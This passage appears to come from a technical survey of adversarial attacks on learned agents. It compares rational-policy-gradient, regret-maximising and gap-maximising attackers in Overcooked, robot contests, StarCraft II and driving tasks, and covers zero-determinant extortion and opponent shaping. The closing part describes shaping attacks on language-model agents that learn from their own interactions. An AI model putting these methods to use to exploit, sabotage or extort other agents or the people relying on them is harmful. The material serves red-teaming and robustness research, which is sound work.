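The third step is unusual because the manipulator doesn't take part in the game that determines $U_V(\theta', \pi_V)$. Its parameters affect the result only through $\theta'$, so the algorithm has to differentiate through the attacker's learning step. With one parameter each and one step of lookahead, the chain rule gives

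$$\frac{\partial U_V}{\partial \phi} = \alpha_1 \, \frac{\partial U_V}{\partial \theta'} \, \frac{\partial^2 U_A}{\partial \phi \, \partial \theta}$$

In the small game, suppose the attacker plays C with probability $c$ and otherwise D, while the manipulator plays A with probability $m$. The attacker earns $cm + (1-c)(1-m)$ against the manipulator. The derivative with respect to $c$ is $2m-1$, so a learning step takes $c$ to $c + \alpha_1(2m-1)$. The real victim always plays A and earns this new $c$. The manipulator therefore lowers $m$ by playing B more often. Once $m$ is below 1/2, the attacker moves towards D because D has a higher payoff than C. The manipulator cannot teach it E, whose payoff is −1 for every $m$.

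Opponent shaping means influencing how another agent learns. Lauffer and colleagues believe they were the first to use it in adversarial training. After training, they discard the manipulator and keep the attacker.

An attacker that has met only the manipulator may behave erratically when the victim does something unfamiliar. The manipulator could even exploit this by keeping the attacker's training as unlike the real game as possible. Lauffer and colleagues therefore add a partner-play term, which gives the attacker some practice with the victim. The attacker maximises

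$$(1-\epsilon)\, U_A(\pi_A, \pi_M) + \epsilon\, U_A(\pi_A, \pi_V)$$

where $\pi_M$ is the manipulator's policy and $\epsilon$ is 0.15 in their coin-collecting game and 0.1 in Overcooked. In the games with the victim, the attacker tries to score well, not to do harm.

This term is compatible with the constraint. An attacker that maximises the weighted sum is best responding to a partner who decides at random, before the game starts, whether to play like the manipulator or like the victim. But a large $\epsilon$ leaves the manipulator little influence. In the small game, D stops being a best response when the combined partner plays A more than half the time, so no manipulator can teach D if $\epsilon$ is above 0.5. Lauffer and colleagues likewise found that too much partner-play removed the manipulator's influence.

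Differentiating through learning takes a lot of computation and is noisy, and the method needs large batches of games. Lauffer and colleagues avoided PPO because they thought its clipping might interfere with the gradients. They also have no proof that the attacker ends up with a best response to anything. In an earlier preprint, they called the algorithm "only an approximate solution" to the constrained problem.

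### The variant that maximises regret

A second version of the attack adds another player, the antagonist, which learns to score as well as it can in the victim's position. The attacker's objective, which the manipulator again pursues on its behalf, is

$$U_V(\pi_A, \pi_N) - U_V(\pi_A, \pi_V)$$

where $\pi_N$ is the antagonist's policy. If the antagonist learns to play perfectly against the attacker, this difference is the victim's regret. In the small game, a victim that plays A has a regret of 1 against D and 0 against both C and E.

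Maximising regret would therefore rule out E even without a constraint. But in longer games, an attacker might recognise the antagonist, cooperate with it and sabotage the victim. To prevent this, Lauffer and colleagues keep the manipulator in this version.

### Attack results

Lauffer and colleagues' main test of the attacks used STORM, a grid world in which two players pick up red and green coins. When the players interact, the game draws one coin at random from each player's collection, and both players receive a reward of 1 if the colours match. In the version used for this test, the players can't see each other's position, so neither can adjust to where its partner goes.

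| How the victim trained | Score in training | Harm-only attack | Basic rational attack | Rational attack with regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Regret-based training without the constraint | 0.13 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Against a harm-only adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The harm-only attacker reduced every victim's score to 0, whether the victim was good or bad, by collecting no coins. The regret variant exposed a real weakness in the self-play victim, while the basic rational attack hardly affected it. Similarly, a second victim scored 0.98 in training and 0.96 against the basic attack, but 0.25 against the regret variant.

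The two unconstrained training methods produced poor victims because their adversaries learned to sabotage. The victim from regret-based training did better against either rational attack than it had during training, which suggests its training partner was harder to work with than an attacker that had to be rational.

The basic attack must have failed against the self-play victim because of its training rather than its objective. Both versions have the same constraint, so if the regret-trained attacker met it, a permitted policy existed that held the victim's reward to 0.16. That policy meets the basic attack's objective better than one that leaves the victim with 0.96. The antagonist may have helped by rewarding the search for a strategy that works with some partner, while the basic attack is trained only on the victim's score. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that the basic attack found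 weaknesses inconsistently, and a developer who had run only that version would have missed a serious flaw.

The basic attack succeeded in Overcooked. A victim that scored 240 with a copy of itself in Cramped Room scored only 4.6 with the attacker. The victim had learned during self-play to move clockwise around its partner. The attacker moved counterclockwise, and the two cooks got in each other's way, each apparently waiting for the other to move. Moving counterclockwise isn't sabotage, since it would work well with a partner who does the same.

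The attack did almost as much damage as blocking the plate dispenser, but here the victim could have avoided it by giving way. According to the preprint, though, the attack found a weakness in only two of five runs, with scores of 4.6 and 15.1.

### How much the constraint rules out

The economist David Pearce proved in 1984 that in a finite two-player game, a strategy is a best response to some opponent strategy unless it is strictly dominated. A strategy is strictly dominated if another one, possibly randomised, gives a higher payoff against everything the opponent could do. The constraint therefore excludes only strictly dominated policies. It works in the small game because C and D always give a higher payoff than E, and it excluded Wreck from the four-action game for the same reason.

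Many games have no such clearly bad option. In STORM, if a partner never collected a coin, the attacker would earn 0 whatever it did, so every policy would be a best response to that partner, including collecting no coins. The harm-only attack that reduced every victim to 0 therefore satisfies the constraint as Lauffer and colleagues define it.

Lauffer and colleagues' algorithm is stricter than their definition. If a manipulator collects no coins, the attacker's reward never changes, so the attacker can't learn from it to do the same. The partner-play term also gives the attacker a reason to collect coins, because it is rewarded whenever it cooperates with a competent victim. They introduced that term to keep the attacker's behaviour stable, but it also breaks ties that the definition leaves open.

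One way to repair the definition would be to require a best response to a partner who takes every available action with nonzero probability. In finite two-player games, this excludes policies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Collecting no coins would fail this requirement, because even a very uncooperative partner would then occasionally have a coin to match.

But neither version of the rule prevents an attacker from hurting itself. Lauffer and colleagues include a game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other. The attacker's reward comes first:

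| Attacker's action | Victim swerves | Victim drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Drive on | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Driving on is the attacker's best response to a victim that swerves, so the constraint permits it. It is also the most harmful action whether the victim swerves or drives on. If the victim always drives on, an attacker that meets the constraint can still crash into it and lose 10, when it could have swerved and lost 1. This crash differs from pure sabotage only in that the victim could also have swerved. The constraint requires only that a policy be a best response to some possible victim, so it does not answer the reviewer who objected to adversarial cars with no regard for their own safety.

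### Sabotage that the hypothetical partner never meets

The constraint also has a gap in games with many steps, because a best response only has to do well in the situations it reaches with its hypothetical partner. In the ultimatum game, a policy of refusing anything below 20 is a best response to a victim that always offers 20, since the attacker never has to carry out the threat. Against a victim that offers 19, the same policy refuses the offer, so the constraint allows the self-sabotage described at the start of this section.

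Wang, Rahman and colleagues make this objection in the December 2026 revision of *ROTATE* (2025). They study teams with a shared reward, and their example is a robot cook that stops for the rest of the game if its partner comes too close. The robot looks competent with a partner that keeps its distance, because that partner never triggers the stop. Once another partner triggers it, nobody can finish a dish.

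The partner-play term should also reduce this kind of sabotage. In situations that arise only with the real victim, training rewards the attacker for scoring well with that victim. A perfectly trained attacker would have no reason to sabotage the game there. But the incentive to score well is weak when $\epsilon$ is small, and the formal constraint doesn't include it.

*ROTATE* uses a different test. It asks whether the best possible partner could still get a good score from each situation that actually comes up. Its training partners maximise the learner's regret across those situations, plus a weighted bonus for the score that they could reach with an ideal partner from there. If $\Lambda$ is the total weight of the bonus, then the ideal partner's average score is at least

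$$\frac{\Lambda}{\Lambda+2}\, R_{\max} + \frac{2}{\Lambda+2}\, R_{\min}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the highest average that any training partner could make possible, and $R_{\min}$ is the lowest average to which any partner could hold the learner. A weight of 2 puts the guarantee halfway between them, and larger weights move it towards $R_{\max}$. (The averages weight the situations slightly differently.)

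Wang, Rahman and colleagues tested this in a five-step cooperative game in which either player can end play at any time, which gives both players −1. Training partners that maximised regret only from the start of the game were almost certain to sabotage it in more than a third of the 341 possible situations. With the new objective, the probability of sabotage was close to zero in every situation. They didn't test rational policy gradient in the same game, so the result doesn't show how often its attackers exploit the gap. Neither rule covers everything the other does. For example, a partner may leave a good score possible in every situation without being a best response to anyone.

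Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) limit the adversary more directly in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*. They train a generative model to imitate many kinds of cooperative play, then freeze it. The adversary can't create its own policy and only chooses which of the model's partners the learner will face. Because the model has learned only from cooperative play, it shouldn't produce deliberate sabotage.

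Even when limited to rational behaviour, harm wasn't a useful aim by itself. An adversary that minimised the score settled on a narrow group of poor partners, including one that stood still in a corner. An adversary that maximised regret kept moving to new partners as the learner improved. In a study with 40 people, the learner trained with the regret-maximising adversary scored 38% higher than the previous best method in the harder of two Overcooked layouts, but did not differ significantly from it in the other.

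Both alternatives measure sabotage by a score that the partners share, so they would need changes for games in which the players' interests partly conflict, whereas the constraint of Lauffer and colleagues already applies to any pair of rewards. The method of Chaudhary and colleagues also needs a large amount of cooperative play to imitate, and its adversary can find only weaknesses that some partner in the model would expose.

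*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a related limit to attacks that disturb a single agent. Its parameter $\alpha$ controls how much reward the agent must still be able to obtain. Agents trained with values between 0.3 and 0.7 performed well across the full range of disturbances, and 0.6 worked best. This is some evidence for limiting attacks by what the victim can still achieve, although the setting has no second player with its own interests.

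### Attackers that the constraint doesn't describe

Real opponents also make mistakes, and a mistake may be a dominated action that no rational attacker would choose. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) compares two plans for a defender in a 16-node security game. One is designed for an attacker that always chooses its best response, and the other allows for errors. In all eight versions of the game tested, the first plan was better only against an attacker that played almost perfectly, while the second did better against confused and noisy attackers.

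The first plan also did worse than expected when the attacker had two options that were equally good for itself and chose the one that hurt the defender more. The defender expected −77.55 and got as little as −78.87, which is less than 2% worse. A rational attacker does little harm here because it must best respond to the defender's actual strategy. The constraint of Lauffer and colleagues allows best responses to any strategy, so the harm can be far greater, as it was in chicken.

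Other attackers are rational but want something that the game's rewards don't measure. *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility* (2025) describes agents that gain from the failure of cooperation itself, such as the organisers of campaigns to polarise online communities. Blocking the task isn't self-sabotage for them, or for a cook whose sponsor pays it to stand in front of the plate dispenser.

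A developer could include such payments in the attacker's reward before applying the constraint. Blocking the dispenser might then count as rational, in which case the constraint would allow it. But the developer would have to guess who might pay the attacker and how much.

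## Which aim beats the victim

Comparing the aims takes experiments because training doesn't always find the best policy. If it did, an own-gain attacker would earn the most for itself, a harm-only attacker would leave the victim with the least, and an attacker with the gap aim would finish furthest ahead. In practice, an attacker trained on one aim can do better at another than an attacker trained on that other aim directly. Guo and colleagues ran the most direct comparison so far, and they judged every attacker by how often it won or avoided losing.

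### The games and the choice of victims

In each of the four robot contests and in StarCraft II, they trained the gap attack and the earlier attack of Gleave and colleagues six times each, varying the initial state between runs. Training lasted 35 million iterations in the robot games and 1.05 million in StarCraft II.

All the attackers in a game faced the same victim, so the six runs show how much training outcomes vary but not how much victims differ. Victims can differ a lot, as the original attack's uneven results in humanoid Sumo showed.

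Guo and colleagues picked the robot victims in a way that favours their own method, the gap attack. They trained an attacker with the earlier method, played it against the available policies, and chose the policy that beat this attacker most often. The victims were therefore selected for resisting the earlier attack, but not the gap attack. They also trained attackers against weaker victims and against one that switched between two policies, but only with the gap attack, so the size of this effect is unknown.

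For StarCraft II, the researchers trained two agents themselves with PPO, using a small map to save computing power, until each won more than 94% of games against the game's built-in bots. They used one of the two agents as the victim.

In Kick and Defend, a game that runs out of time counts as a save. In Sumo, a game is a draw if time runs out or if a player falls from the ring without having touched its opponent. StarCraft II games that run out of time are also draws, worth 0 to both sides, but the players keep whatever they earned during play for kills and resources.

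### Win rates

| Game | Wins, gap attack | Wins, earlier attack | Mean difference in points (standard deviation) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 80% | 70% | 8.2 (2.8) | 0.002 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 73% | 51% | 24.1 (9.4) | 0.003 |
| Sumo, humanoids | 51% | 36% | 14.6 (9.0) | 0.007 |
| Sumo, ants | Few | Few | 37.5 (6.2), counting draws | below 0.001 |
| StarCraft II | 98% | 31% | 56.9 (13.2) | 0.002 |

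The win rates are the highest averages the six runs reached during training. The mean differences come from a separate run-by-run comparison and don't exactly match the win rates. The gap attackers won or drew 81% of games in Kick and Defend, 73% in You Shall Not Pass, 86% in humanoid Sumo, 88% in ant Sumo and 98% in StarCraft II.

Six runs are enough to show that the gap attack usually beat the earlier one against these victims, but not that its aim was the reason. In humanoid Sumo, for example, the earlier attackers did worse even at maximizing their own end-of-game score. A Sumo player loses as many points for a draw as for a defeat, so its average end-of-game score depends only on how often it wins. The gap attackers won 51% of games, for an average of +20, and the earlier attackers won 36%, for an average of −280. The earlier method failed to learn a policy that would have served its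 own aim better, so this result is little evidence about which aim does more harm.

Ant Sumo has the smallest p-value, but that result depends on counting draws as successes. Neither attack won many games. The gap attackers learned to jump to the ground without touching the victim, which counts as a draw under the rules. An own-gain attacker has no reason to learn this. The two aims favour different behaviour in this game, and which attack is better depends on how the attacker values a draw.

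An attacker can also train several times and keep only its best policy. Guo and colleagues tested the strongest attacker from each set of six over 100 games, and the picture changes:

| Game | Avoided losing, strongest gap attacker | Avoided losing, strongest earlier attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 91% | 83% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 89% | 84% |
| Sumo, humanoids | 94% | 93% |
| Sumo, ants | 89% | 61% |
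| StarCraft II | 98% | 64% |

With 100 matches per test, chance could account for the differences in the first three games. Much of the gap attack's lead in You Shall Not Pass seems to come from succeeding more reliably, since the best run of the earlier attack was nearly as good. The 86% that Gleave and colleagues originally reported for that game was the best of five runs, which helps explain why it is so far above the 51% average here.

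The choice of attack affected the win rate most in StarCraft II. In one test of the earlier attack, 46% of games ended in a draw, so they must have reached the time limit. One would expect this from an attacker that is rewarded for collecting resources and can keep doing so until time runs out.

### Training on harm alone

Guo and colleagues also trained attackers on only half of their objective, lowering the victim's reward. In both Sumo games, these harm-only attackers kept the victim from winning about as well as or better than the gap attackers. They won fewer games than the gap attackers, as expected, since they had no reason to prefer a win to a draw.

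In StarCraft II, the harm-only attackers never won or drew a game. According to the supplement, this is because an attack in that game takes preparation. By the time an attacker has found the victim's base, the victim has an army strong enough to beat it, and lowering the victim's reward doesn't directly reward the attacker for building an army of its own.

Another set of attackers also tried to widen the gap between their own reward and the victim's, but without the guarantee that the gap never shrinks. Their objective was TRPO's objective for their own reward minus a neural network's estimate of the victim's value. They won far less often than the full method in every game, and did worse than the earlier attack in every game except You Shall Not Pass. In StarCraft II, they never won or drew.

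Guo and colleagues blame the missing guarantee, but the weaker version may have had a more basic problem. It subtracted the output of a value network, which estimates how well the victim will do from a given state. That output doesn't change directly when the attacker's action probabilities change, so subtracting it may have given the attacker very little information about which actions to use more often. If so, the runs show that this was a poor way to pursue the gap, but they don't show whether a simple method with a usable learning signal would have needed the guarantee.

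### What the earlier attack was for

The reviewer who worried about adversarial cars that crash into their victims also objected to the baseline. The reviewer thought Guo and colleagues had "subtly mischaracterized" the earlier attack by treating it as self-interested, when it was meant to minimise a particular victim's reward. These aims differ in StarCraft II, where the reviewer thought a suitable baseline would train on the victim's reward.

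There is evidence for both readings. Gleave and colleagues defined the attacker's objective as the sum of its own rewards, and in their experiments it received a negative reward for a draw. Penalising draws suits an attacker trained to win, but not one trained only to stop the victim from winning. However, Lauffer and colleagues, who include Michael Dennis, a co-author of the original paper, describe that paper's adversarial training as minimising the victim's reward.

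Guo and colleagues replied that when they trained an attacker only to harm the victim, the method sometimes worked but did not outperform theirs, and it failed completely in StarCraft II. They accepted that this training is more likely than the earlier attack to produce an adversarial policy, but argued that it is unrealistic wherever an attacker needs some self-interest to make progress, as in StarCraft II or driving.

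This only partly answers the reviewer. The suggested baseline would most naturally be the earlier attack, which uses ordinary PPO, with its reward replaced by the negative of the victim's reward. The harm-only runs instead used half of the new objective, so the clipping fault described earlier may have contributed to their failure in StarCraft II.

### The same attacks without intermediate rewards

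The most useful evidence on this dispute comes from the zero-sum version of StarCraft II mentioned earlier, which Guo and colleagues added as a control for another reason. Both attacks won about 98% of games in this version, which has no intermediate rewards.

In this version of the game, the attacker's reward is exactly the negative of the victim's, so the earlier attack is the same as the baseline the reviewer had asked for, which was PPO trained to minimise the victim's reward. It did as well as the gap attack.

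It also became more like the original attack by Gleave and colleagues, which trained on the result alone. The 31% win rate in the main experiment came from a version that added rewards for resources and kills, which an attacker can ignore if its only goal is to win.

The control also shows that a lack of reward for preparation can't be the whole reason the harm-only attackers failed. The attacker in the control trained on the result alone, so it got no reward for building an army either. It still learned from wins and losses that it needed one, on the same map where the harm-only attackers failed.

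The victim's intermediate rewards may have steered the harm-only attackers away from winning. In the main experiment, the victim earned reward for killing enemies and collecting resources. An attacker can reduce those rewards by building few units for the victim to kill, or by losing quickly so that the victim has little time to collect anything. Whether this lowers the victim's total reward depends on how large those rewards are compared with the reward for winning. Guo and colleagues reported how many games the harm-only attackers won but not how much they reduced the victim's reward, so these attackers may have been better at reducing it than their win record suggests.

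The gap attack's one remaining advantage was speed. It needed about 1.6 million iterations without intermediate rewards and half as many with them. The control runs lasted up to 1.8 million iterations, while the main runs stopped at 1.05 million. If the control runs had also stopped there, training on the result alone might have seemed less effective.

Halving the number of games matters a great deal if every game against the victim costs money or risks detection. The saving in computing time is smaller, because the gap attack takes about 1.4 times as long to train for the same number of iterations. If the earlier attack also needs 1.6 million iterations when it trains on the result alone, the gap attack would save roughly 30% of the running time.

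The 67-point difference in StarCraft II win rates therefore mainly reflects reward design. Intermediate rewards distract an attacker trained only on its own reward, because it can earn them without hurting the victim. Subtracting the victim's reward removes much of this distraction and keeps the frequent feedback. Dropping the intermediate rewards also removes much of the distraction but slows learning. Neither result shows that an attacker should maximize the gap between its reward and the victim's for its own sake.

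### The gap attack as a baseline in later work

Other researchers have repeated the comparison in the robot games and mostly found the same ranking. Bui and colleagues found that the gap attack won more often than the earlier attack in every game except ant Sumo, where it mostly drew.

Attackers trained with an ordinary algorithm on the difference between the two rewards matched or beat those trained with Guo and colleagues' special algorithm in most of the games. This suggests that the special algorithm isn't necessary, but doesn't prove it, because the first group also used an imitator.

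Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, used both attacks as baselines in three robot games and three driving tasks. For their own attack, they had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, write the attacker's reward. In each round, GPT-4o wrote four reward functions, and the researchers briefly trained an attacker on each. GPT-4o then used the training records to choose the best function, which became the starting point for the next round. Four rounds were enough, and the final attacker then trained on the winning reward with ordinary PPO.

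| Task | Earlier attack | Gap attack | Reward written by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo, humanoids | 37% | 51% | 60% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 51% | 74% | 80% |
| Kick and Defend | 68% | 80% | 87% |
| Merging onto a highway | 33% | 38% | 53% |
| Leaving a highway | 28% | 41% | 51% |
| Another car cutting in from a ramp | 27% | 33% | 51% |

The figures are attack success rates. In the robot games, the rates for the two older attacks are within two points of the original results. A second stage of training, which focused on the moments when a bad move would hurt the victim most, raised the success rates of all three methods by 3 to 8 points and did not change their ranking.

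The reward that GPT-4o wrote for humanoid Sumo encourages the attacker to stay upright, control the ring and unbalance its opponent, and adds a bonus for the result. It doesn't correspond to any of the four aims. It emphasizes stability early in training and shifts towards aggression as the attacker starts to win. Shifting the weights this way worked better than either fixed reward in all six tasks. The comparison isn't quite even, because Jiang and colleagues tried many rewards and kept the ones that worked, while each baseline had only one. Still, plain PPO with a well-chosen training reward beat the gap attack, though it offers no guarantee about the gap.

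Of the tasks compared, the driving tasks are closest to a game with shared interests, because a collision can damage both cars. The gap attack had a smaller lead over the earlier attack in these tasks (5, 13 and 6 points) than in the robot games (12 to 23 points). But the results include only success rates, so they don't show whether an attacker wrecked its own car, which is where the aims should differ most.

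Peng and colleagues describe the gap aim in their work on neutral attackers but didn't test it. They compared their reward, built from visible signs that the victim was failing, with what they call the traditional reward. They say earlier work simply used the negative of the victim's reward. In battles between two groups of eight marines, their reward cut the victims' win rate by 80 points and the traditional one cut it by 20. With two attackers, training took 2 million episodes instead of 18 million. On a harder map, where the victims were easier to disrupt, both rewards cut the win rate by 90 points.

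If the traditional reward was the negative of the victim's, both sets of attackers had the same goal of making the victim fail. The large difference on the easier map would then come entirely from how well each reward guided learning. Peng and colleagues suggest that one reason for the difference is that, early in training, an attacker that receives only the negative of the victim's reward gets mostly negative feedback and struggles to improve.

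Some researchers have adopted the gap objective without comparing it with any other. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker that disturbs a walking robot's sensor readings and motor commands. They used the clipped objective of Guo and colleagues exactly as printed, including the minus sign that weakens the clipping.

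Their attacker reduced the success rate of robots trained without disturbances to zero, while random disturbances left it at 77%. But they compared it only with random disturbances and with an attacker that never paused, so the result doesn't show that the gap was a better objective than any other. They chose this objective because they believed a zero-sum attacker has no guarantee of continuous improvement. However, Zhang and colleagues hold the robot's policy fixed while the attacker trains, so TRPO's original guarantee would have applied at that stage too.

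### An experiment that could settle it

A fair comparison would train five kinds of attacker against the same victims. Four would follow the own-gain, harm-only, gap and rational-harm aims, with the gap attacker using the algorithm of Guo and colleagues. The fifth would use plain PPO on the difference between the two rewards. If it did as well as the gap attacker, the algorithm would add no benefit beyond that of the aim itself. The harm-only attacker should also use plain PPO, so that a fault in the clipping isn't mistaken for a fault in the aim.

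To compare aims, researchers would need to choose several victims in each game without reference to any of the attacks, and train every attacker for the same number of games, enough for the slowest to stop improving. Where a game has intermediate rewards, training each attacker with and without them would separate the effect of the aim from the effect of the feedback.

The experiment should report both players' rewards, so that readers can judge each attacker by any of the aims. Win rates alone wouldn't be enough, because a game with shared interests may have no winner. In such a game, an attacker that takes a little while the victim still does well can achieve its own aim better than one that leaves both players with low rewards.

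The games must also have outcomes that are bad for both players. Driving would qualify if a collision lowered both cars' payoffs, and so would the ultimatum game described earlier, in which the players lose a surplus of 40 if they fail to make a deal. The choice of victim matters even in these games. Suppose the victim accepts 5 units out of 100, as GPT-OSS-120B did. No other outcome that this victim would accept is better for the attacker or worse for the victim, so all four aims lead to the same demand.

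Now suppose the victim refuses anything below 55. An own-gain attacker should offer 55, keeping a surplus of 15 and leaving the victim with 25. Harm-only and gap attackers should refuse to deal, since refusing leaves both sides with nothing. The aims lead to different behavior only when the victim can protect itself from a bad deal, so an experiment that used only gullible victims would show no difference between them.

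## What changes when the victim can adapt

A victim that keeps losing may change how it plays. Most experiments described so far rule this out by fixing the victim's policy, an assumption that Gleave and colleagues consider realistic for deployed systems. Guo and colleagues imagine a game company that releases a finished agent, which an attacker then trains against.

Research on repeated games usually assumes that the victim responds. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, point out that language-model agents may keep training on data from their own interactions, and that an opponent could exploit them by influencing what they learn. Opponent shaping, which Lauffer and colleagues use to train an attacker, would then itself be a form of attack. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) includes opponent shaping among its case studies.

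### What an attacker gains by committing first

In the four-action game, the own-gain attacker chose Share against a victim that always plays L. Suppose instead that they play the game many times, the attacker picks one action and never changes it, and the victim learns its best reply to that action.

| Attacker commits to | Victim's best reply | Attacker's reward | Victim's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
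| Share | L | 5 | 4 |
| Squeeze | R | 3 | 2 |
| Spoil | R | 6 | 1 |
| Wreck | Either | −2 | −3 |

The own-gain attacker now prefers Spoil. While the victim still plays L, Spoil earns the attacker 1 per round instead of the 5 from Share, but once the victim switches to R, Spoil earns 6. With a discount factor of 0.99, the early loss is worth accepting if the victim switches within 22 rounds. The victim ends up with 1 instead of 4, even though switching was the right reply to Spoil.

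When the victim can adapt, attackers with the gap and rational-harm aims also choose Spoil, and only the harm-only attacker still chooses Wreck. Against the fixed victim, each of the four aims led to a different action.

In a zero-sum game, an attacker gains nothing by committing first if the victim best responds, because the victim then always gets at least the value of the game. The attacker also cannot make a credible conditional threat, because any action that hurts the victim benefits the attacker, who would take it whether or not the victim complied. A conditional threat requires an outcome that is bad for both players, which the attacker would rather avoid if the victim complies.

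### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is the clearest example of a game in which one player can threaten to punish the other. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. A player gets more from any single round by defecting, but players who meet repeatedly can reward cooperation and punish defection in later rounds.

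Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can tie the two long-run averages together, whatever the other player does. If the attacker averages $s_A$ and the victim $s_V$, the attacker can enforce

$$s_A - 1 = \chi\,(s_V - 1)$$

Each side of the equation contains a surplus over the 1 that mutual defection pays. The number $\chi$ is the extortion factor, and with $\chi = 3$ the attacker's surplus is always three times the victim's. The attacker needs to remember only the previous round:

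| Previous round | Attacker's surplus | Victim's surplus | Attacker's minus 3 × victim's | Chance that the attacker cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Only the attacker cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson prove the result with determinants, which is why they call these zero-determinant strategies, but there is a shorter argument. Let the attacker's cooperation count as 1 and its defection as 0. The last column sets the expected change in this number from one round to the next. After mutual cooperation, for example, it changes by 11/13 − 1, or −4/26. In every row, the change is 1/26 of the entry in the fourth column. The number stays between 0 and 1, so its changes must average zero over a long game. The fourth column must then average zero too,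 which is the enforced relation. The argument makes no assumption about the victim's policy, so the relation holds even if the victim has a longer memory.

If the victim always cooperates, the attacker cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in the other 4. The attacker averages 41/11 (about 3.73) per round, and the victim averages 21/11 (about 1.91). If the victim always defects, both soon get 1 per round. The victim can raise its surplus above 1 only by raising the attacker's three times as much.

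A victim gives in to extortion because it maximises its own reward. In simulations with an extortion factor of 5, Press and Dyson let the victim make small changes that each improved its score. The victim always ended up at the attacker's best outcome, where the attacker scored 3.94 and the victim 1.59. The attacker doesn't have to watch or respond to the victim's progress, so Press and Dyson suggest that it fix its strategy.

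An attacker facing a victim that can adapt must leave it some reason to cooperate. As the extortion factor grows, the attacker's average payoff approaches 4.33 and the victim's falls towards 1. Against a fixed victim that always cooperated, an attacker maximizing its own payoff would defect every time and get 5, leaving the victim with 0. The ability to adapt therefore protects a victim from the worst exploitation. But a victim fixed on tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, would do better still, because the attacker's best reply is to cooperate, which gives both players 3.

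A fixed policy is a commitment, and a defender can use one too. In *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply zero-determinant strategies to a defender that shifts protection between several targets while an attacker learns to respond. They prove that, under suitable conditions, these strategies can serve the defender as well as its best possible commitment, which is much harder to compute.

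### Refusing to pay

A victim can refuse extortion by defecting. With an extortion factor of 3, the victim then loses a surplus of about 0.91 per round and the attacker loses 2.73. If the attacker responds by lowering its factor to 1, full cooperation gives each player a surplus of 2, which leaves the victim 1.09 per round better off than under extortion. The victim would recover its losses from twelve rounds of refusal after ten rounds on these terms. Press and Dyson compare this to rejecting an unfair offer in the ultimatum game. Refusal works only if the attacker still adjusts its policy in response; otherwise, the victim just loses its share.

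Some people refuse to give in to extortion even when giving in would earn them more. According to *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015), the first laboratory test, by Hilbe and colleagues, found that people cooperated only half as often with extortionate strategies as with generous ones, so the generous strategies earned more. The 2015 study found the opposite and suggested that the earlier participants may have had too few opportunities to learn. If so, the results with human players depend on how long they have to learn that giving in earns them more.

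Extortion also fails against itself. Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak made this point in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a collection of comments published by the website Edge. If each player guarantees itself twice the other's surplus, both surpluses must be zero. As an extortionate strategy spreads through a population, it meets more copies of itself and earns nothing extra from them.

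### Attackers that learn to shape

Press and Dyson derived their strategies by hand. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker to find such strategies itself. Their victim was a naive learner, which treats the other player as a fixed part of its surroundings and adjusts its policy slightly after each repeated game. The attacker chose a new policy for each game and trained to maximise its total reward over 100 of the victim's updates.

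The reduction that makes a fixed victim easy to attack also applies to a victim whose policy changes under a fixed learning rule. If the victim's current parameters count as part of the state, the attacker again faces a single-agent problem. But each practice game for the attacker is now a full training run for the victim, and the attacker needs thousands of these games, each against a victim that starts afresh. Someone attacking a deployed system would need copies of it to practise on.

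In Lu and colleagues' payoffs, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2, while a lone defector gets 0 and the other player −3. The attacker averaged −0.51 and the naive learner −2.14. No extortionate strategy alone could have pushed the victim below −2. The attacker did so by switching between a policy close to extortion and plain defection, and the learner adapted too slowly to find the best reply to either.

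Lu and colleagues therefore tried a victim without this lag, one that could see the attacker's next policy and calculate a near-perfect reply before each game. The attacker still averaged −0.71, better than mutual cooperation. If the victim cooperated throughout, its own average would have been about −1.58, which corresponds to an extortion factor of about 3.

A victim that replies perfectly would be safe in a zero-sum game, but a slow learner would not. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 from the other if their choices match and loses 1 if they don't. Either player can secure an average of 0 by choosing at random, but the attacker won 0.20 per round from the naive learner. Attackers that see the victim's behaviour over a longer period can win far more. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) reports a score of 0.9 for one that could remember earlier games. An attacker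 can therefore exploit slow or predictable learning in any game, but can extort a victim that replies perfectly only if the game is general-sum.

### Language models and learning within a game

Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this kind of attack to language models. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and each answered with a single word. The victim updated its weights after every 20 rounds. The attacker saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after the victim had updated several times. The last column below gives the victim's security level, the average it could have guaranteed itself.

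| Game | Two ordinary learners | Attacker | Victim | Victim's security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 | 1 |
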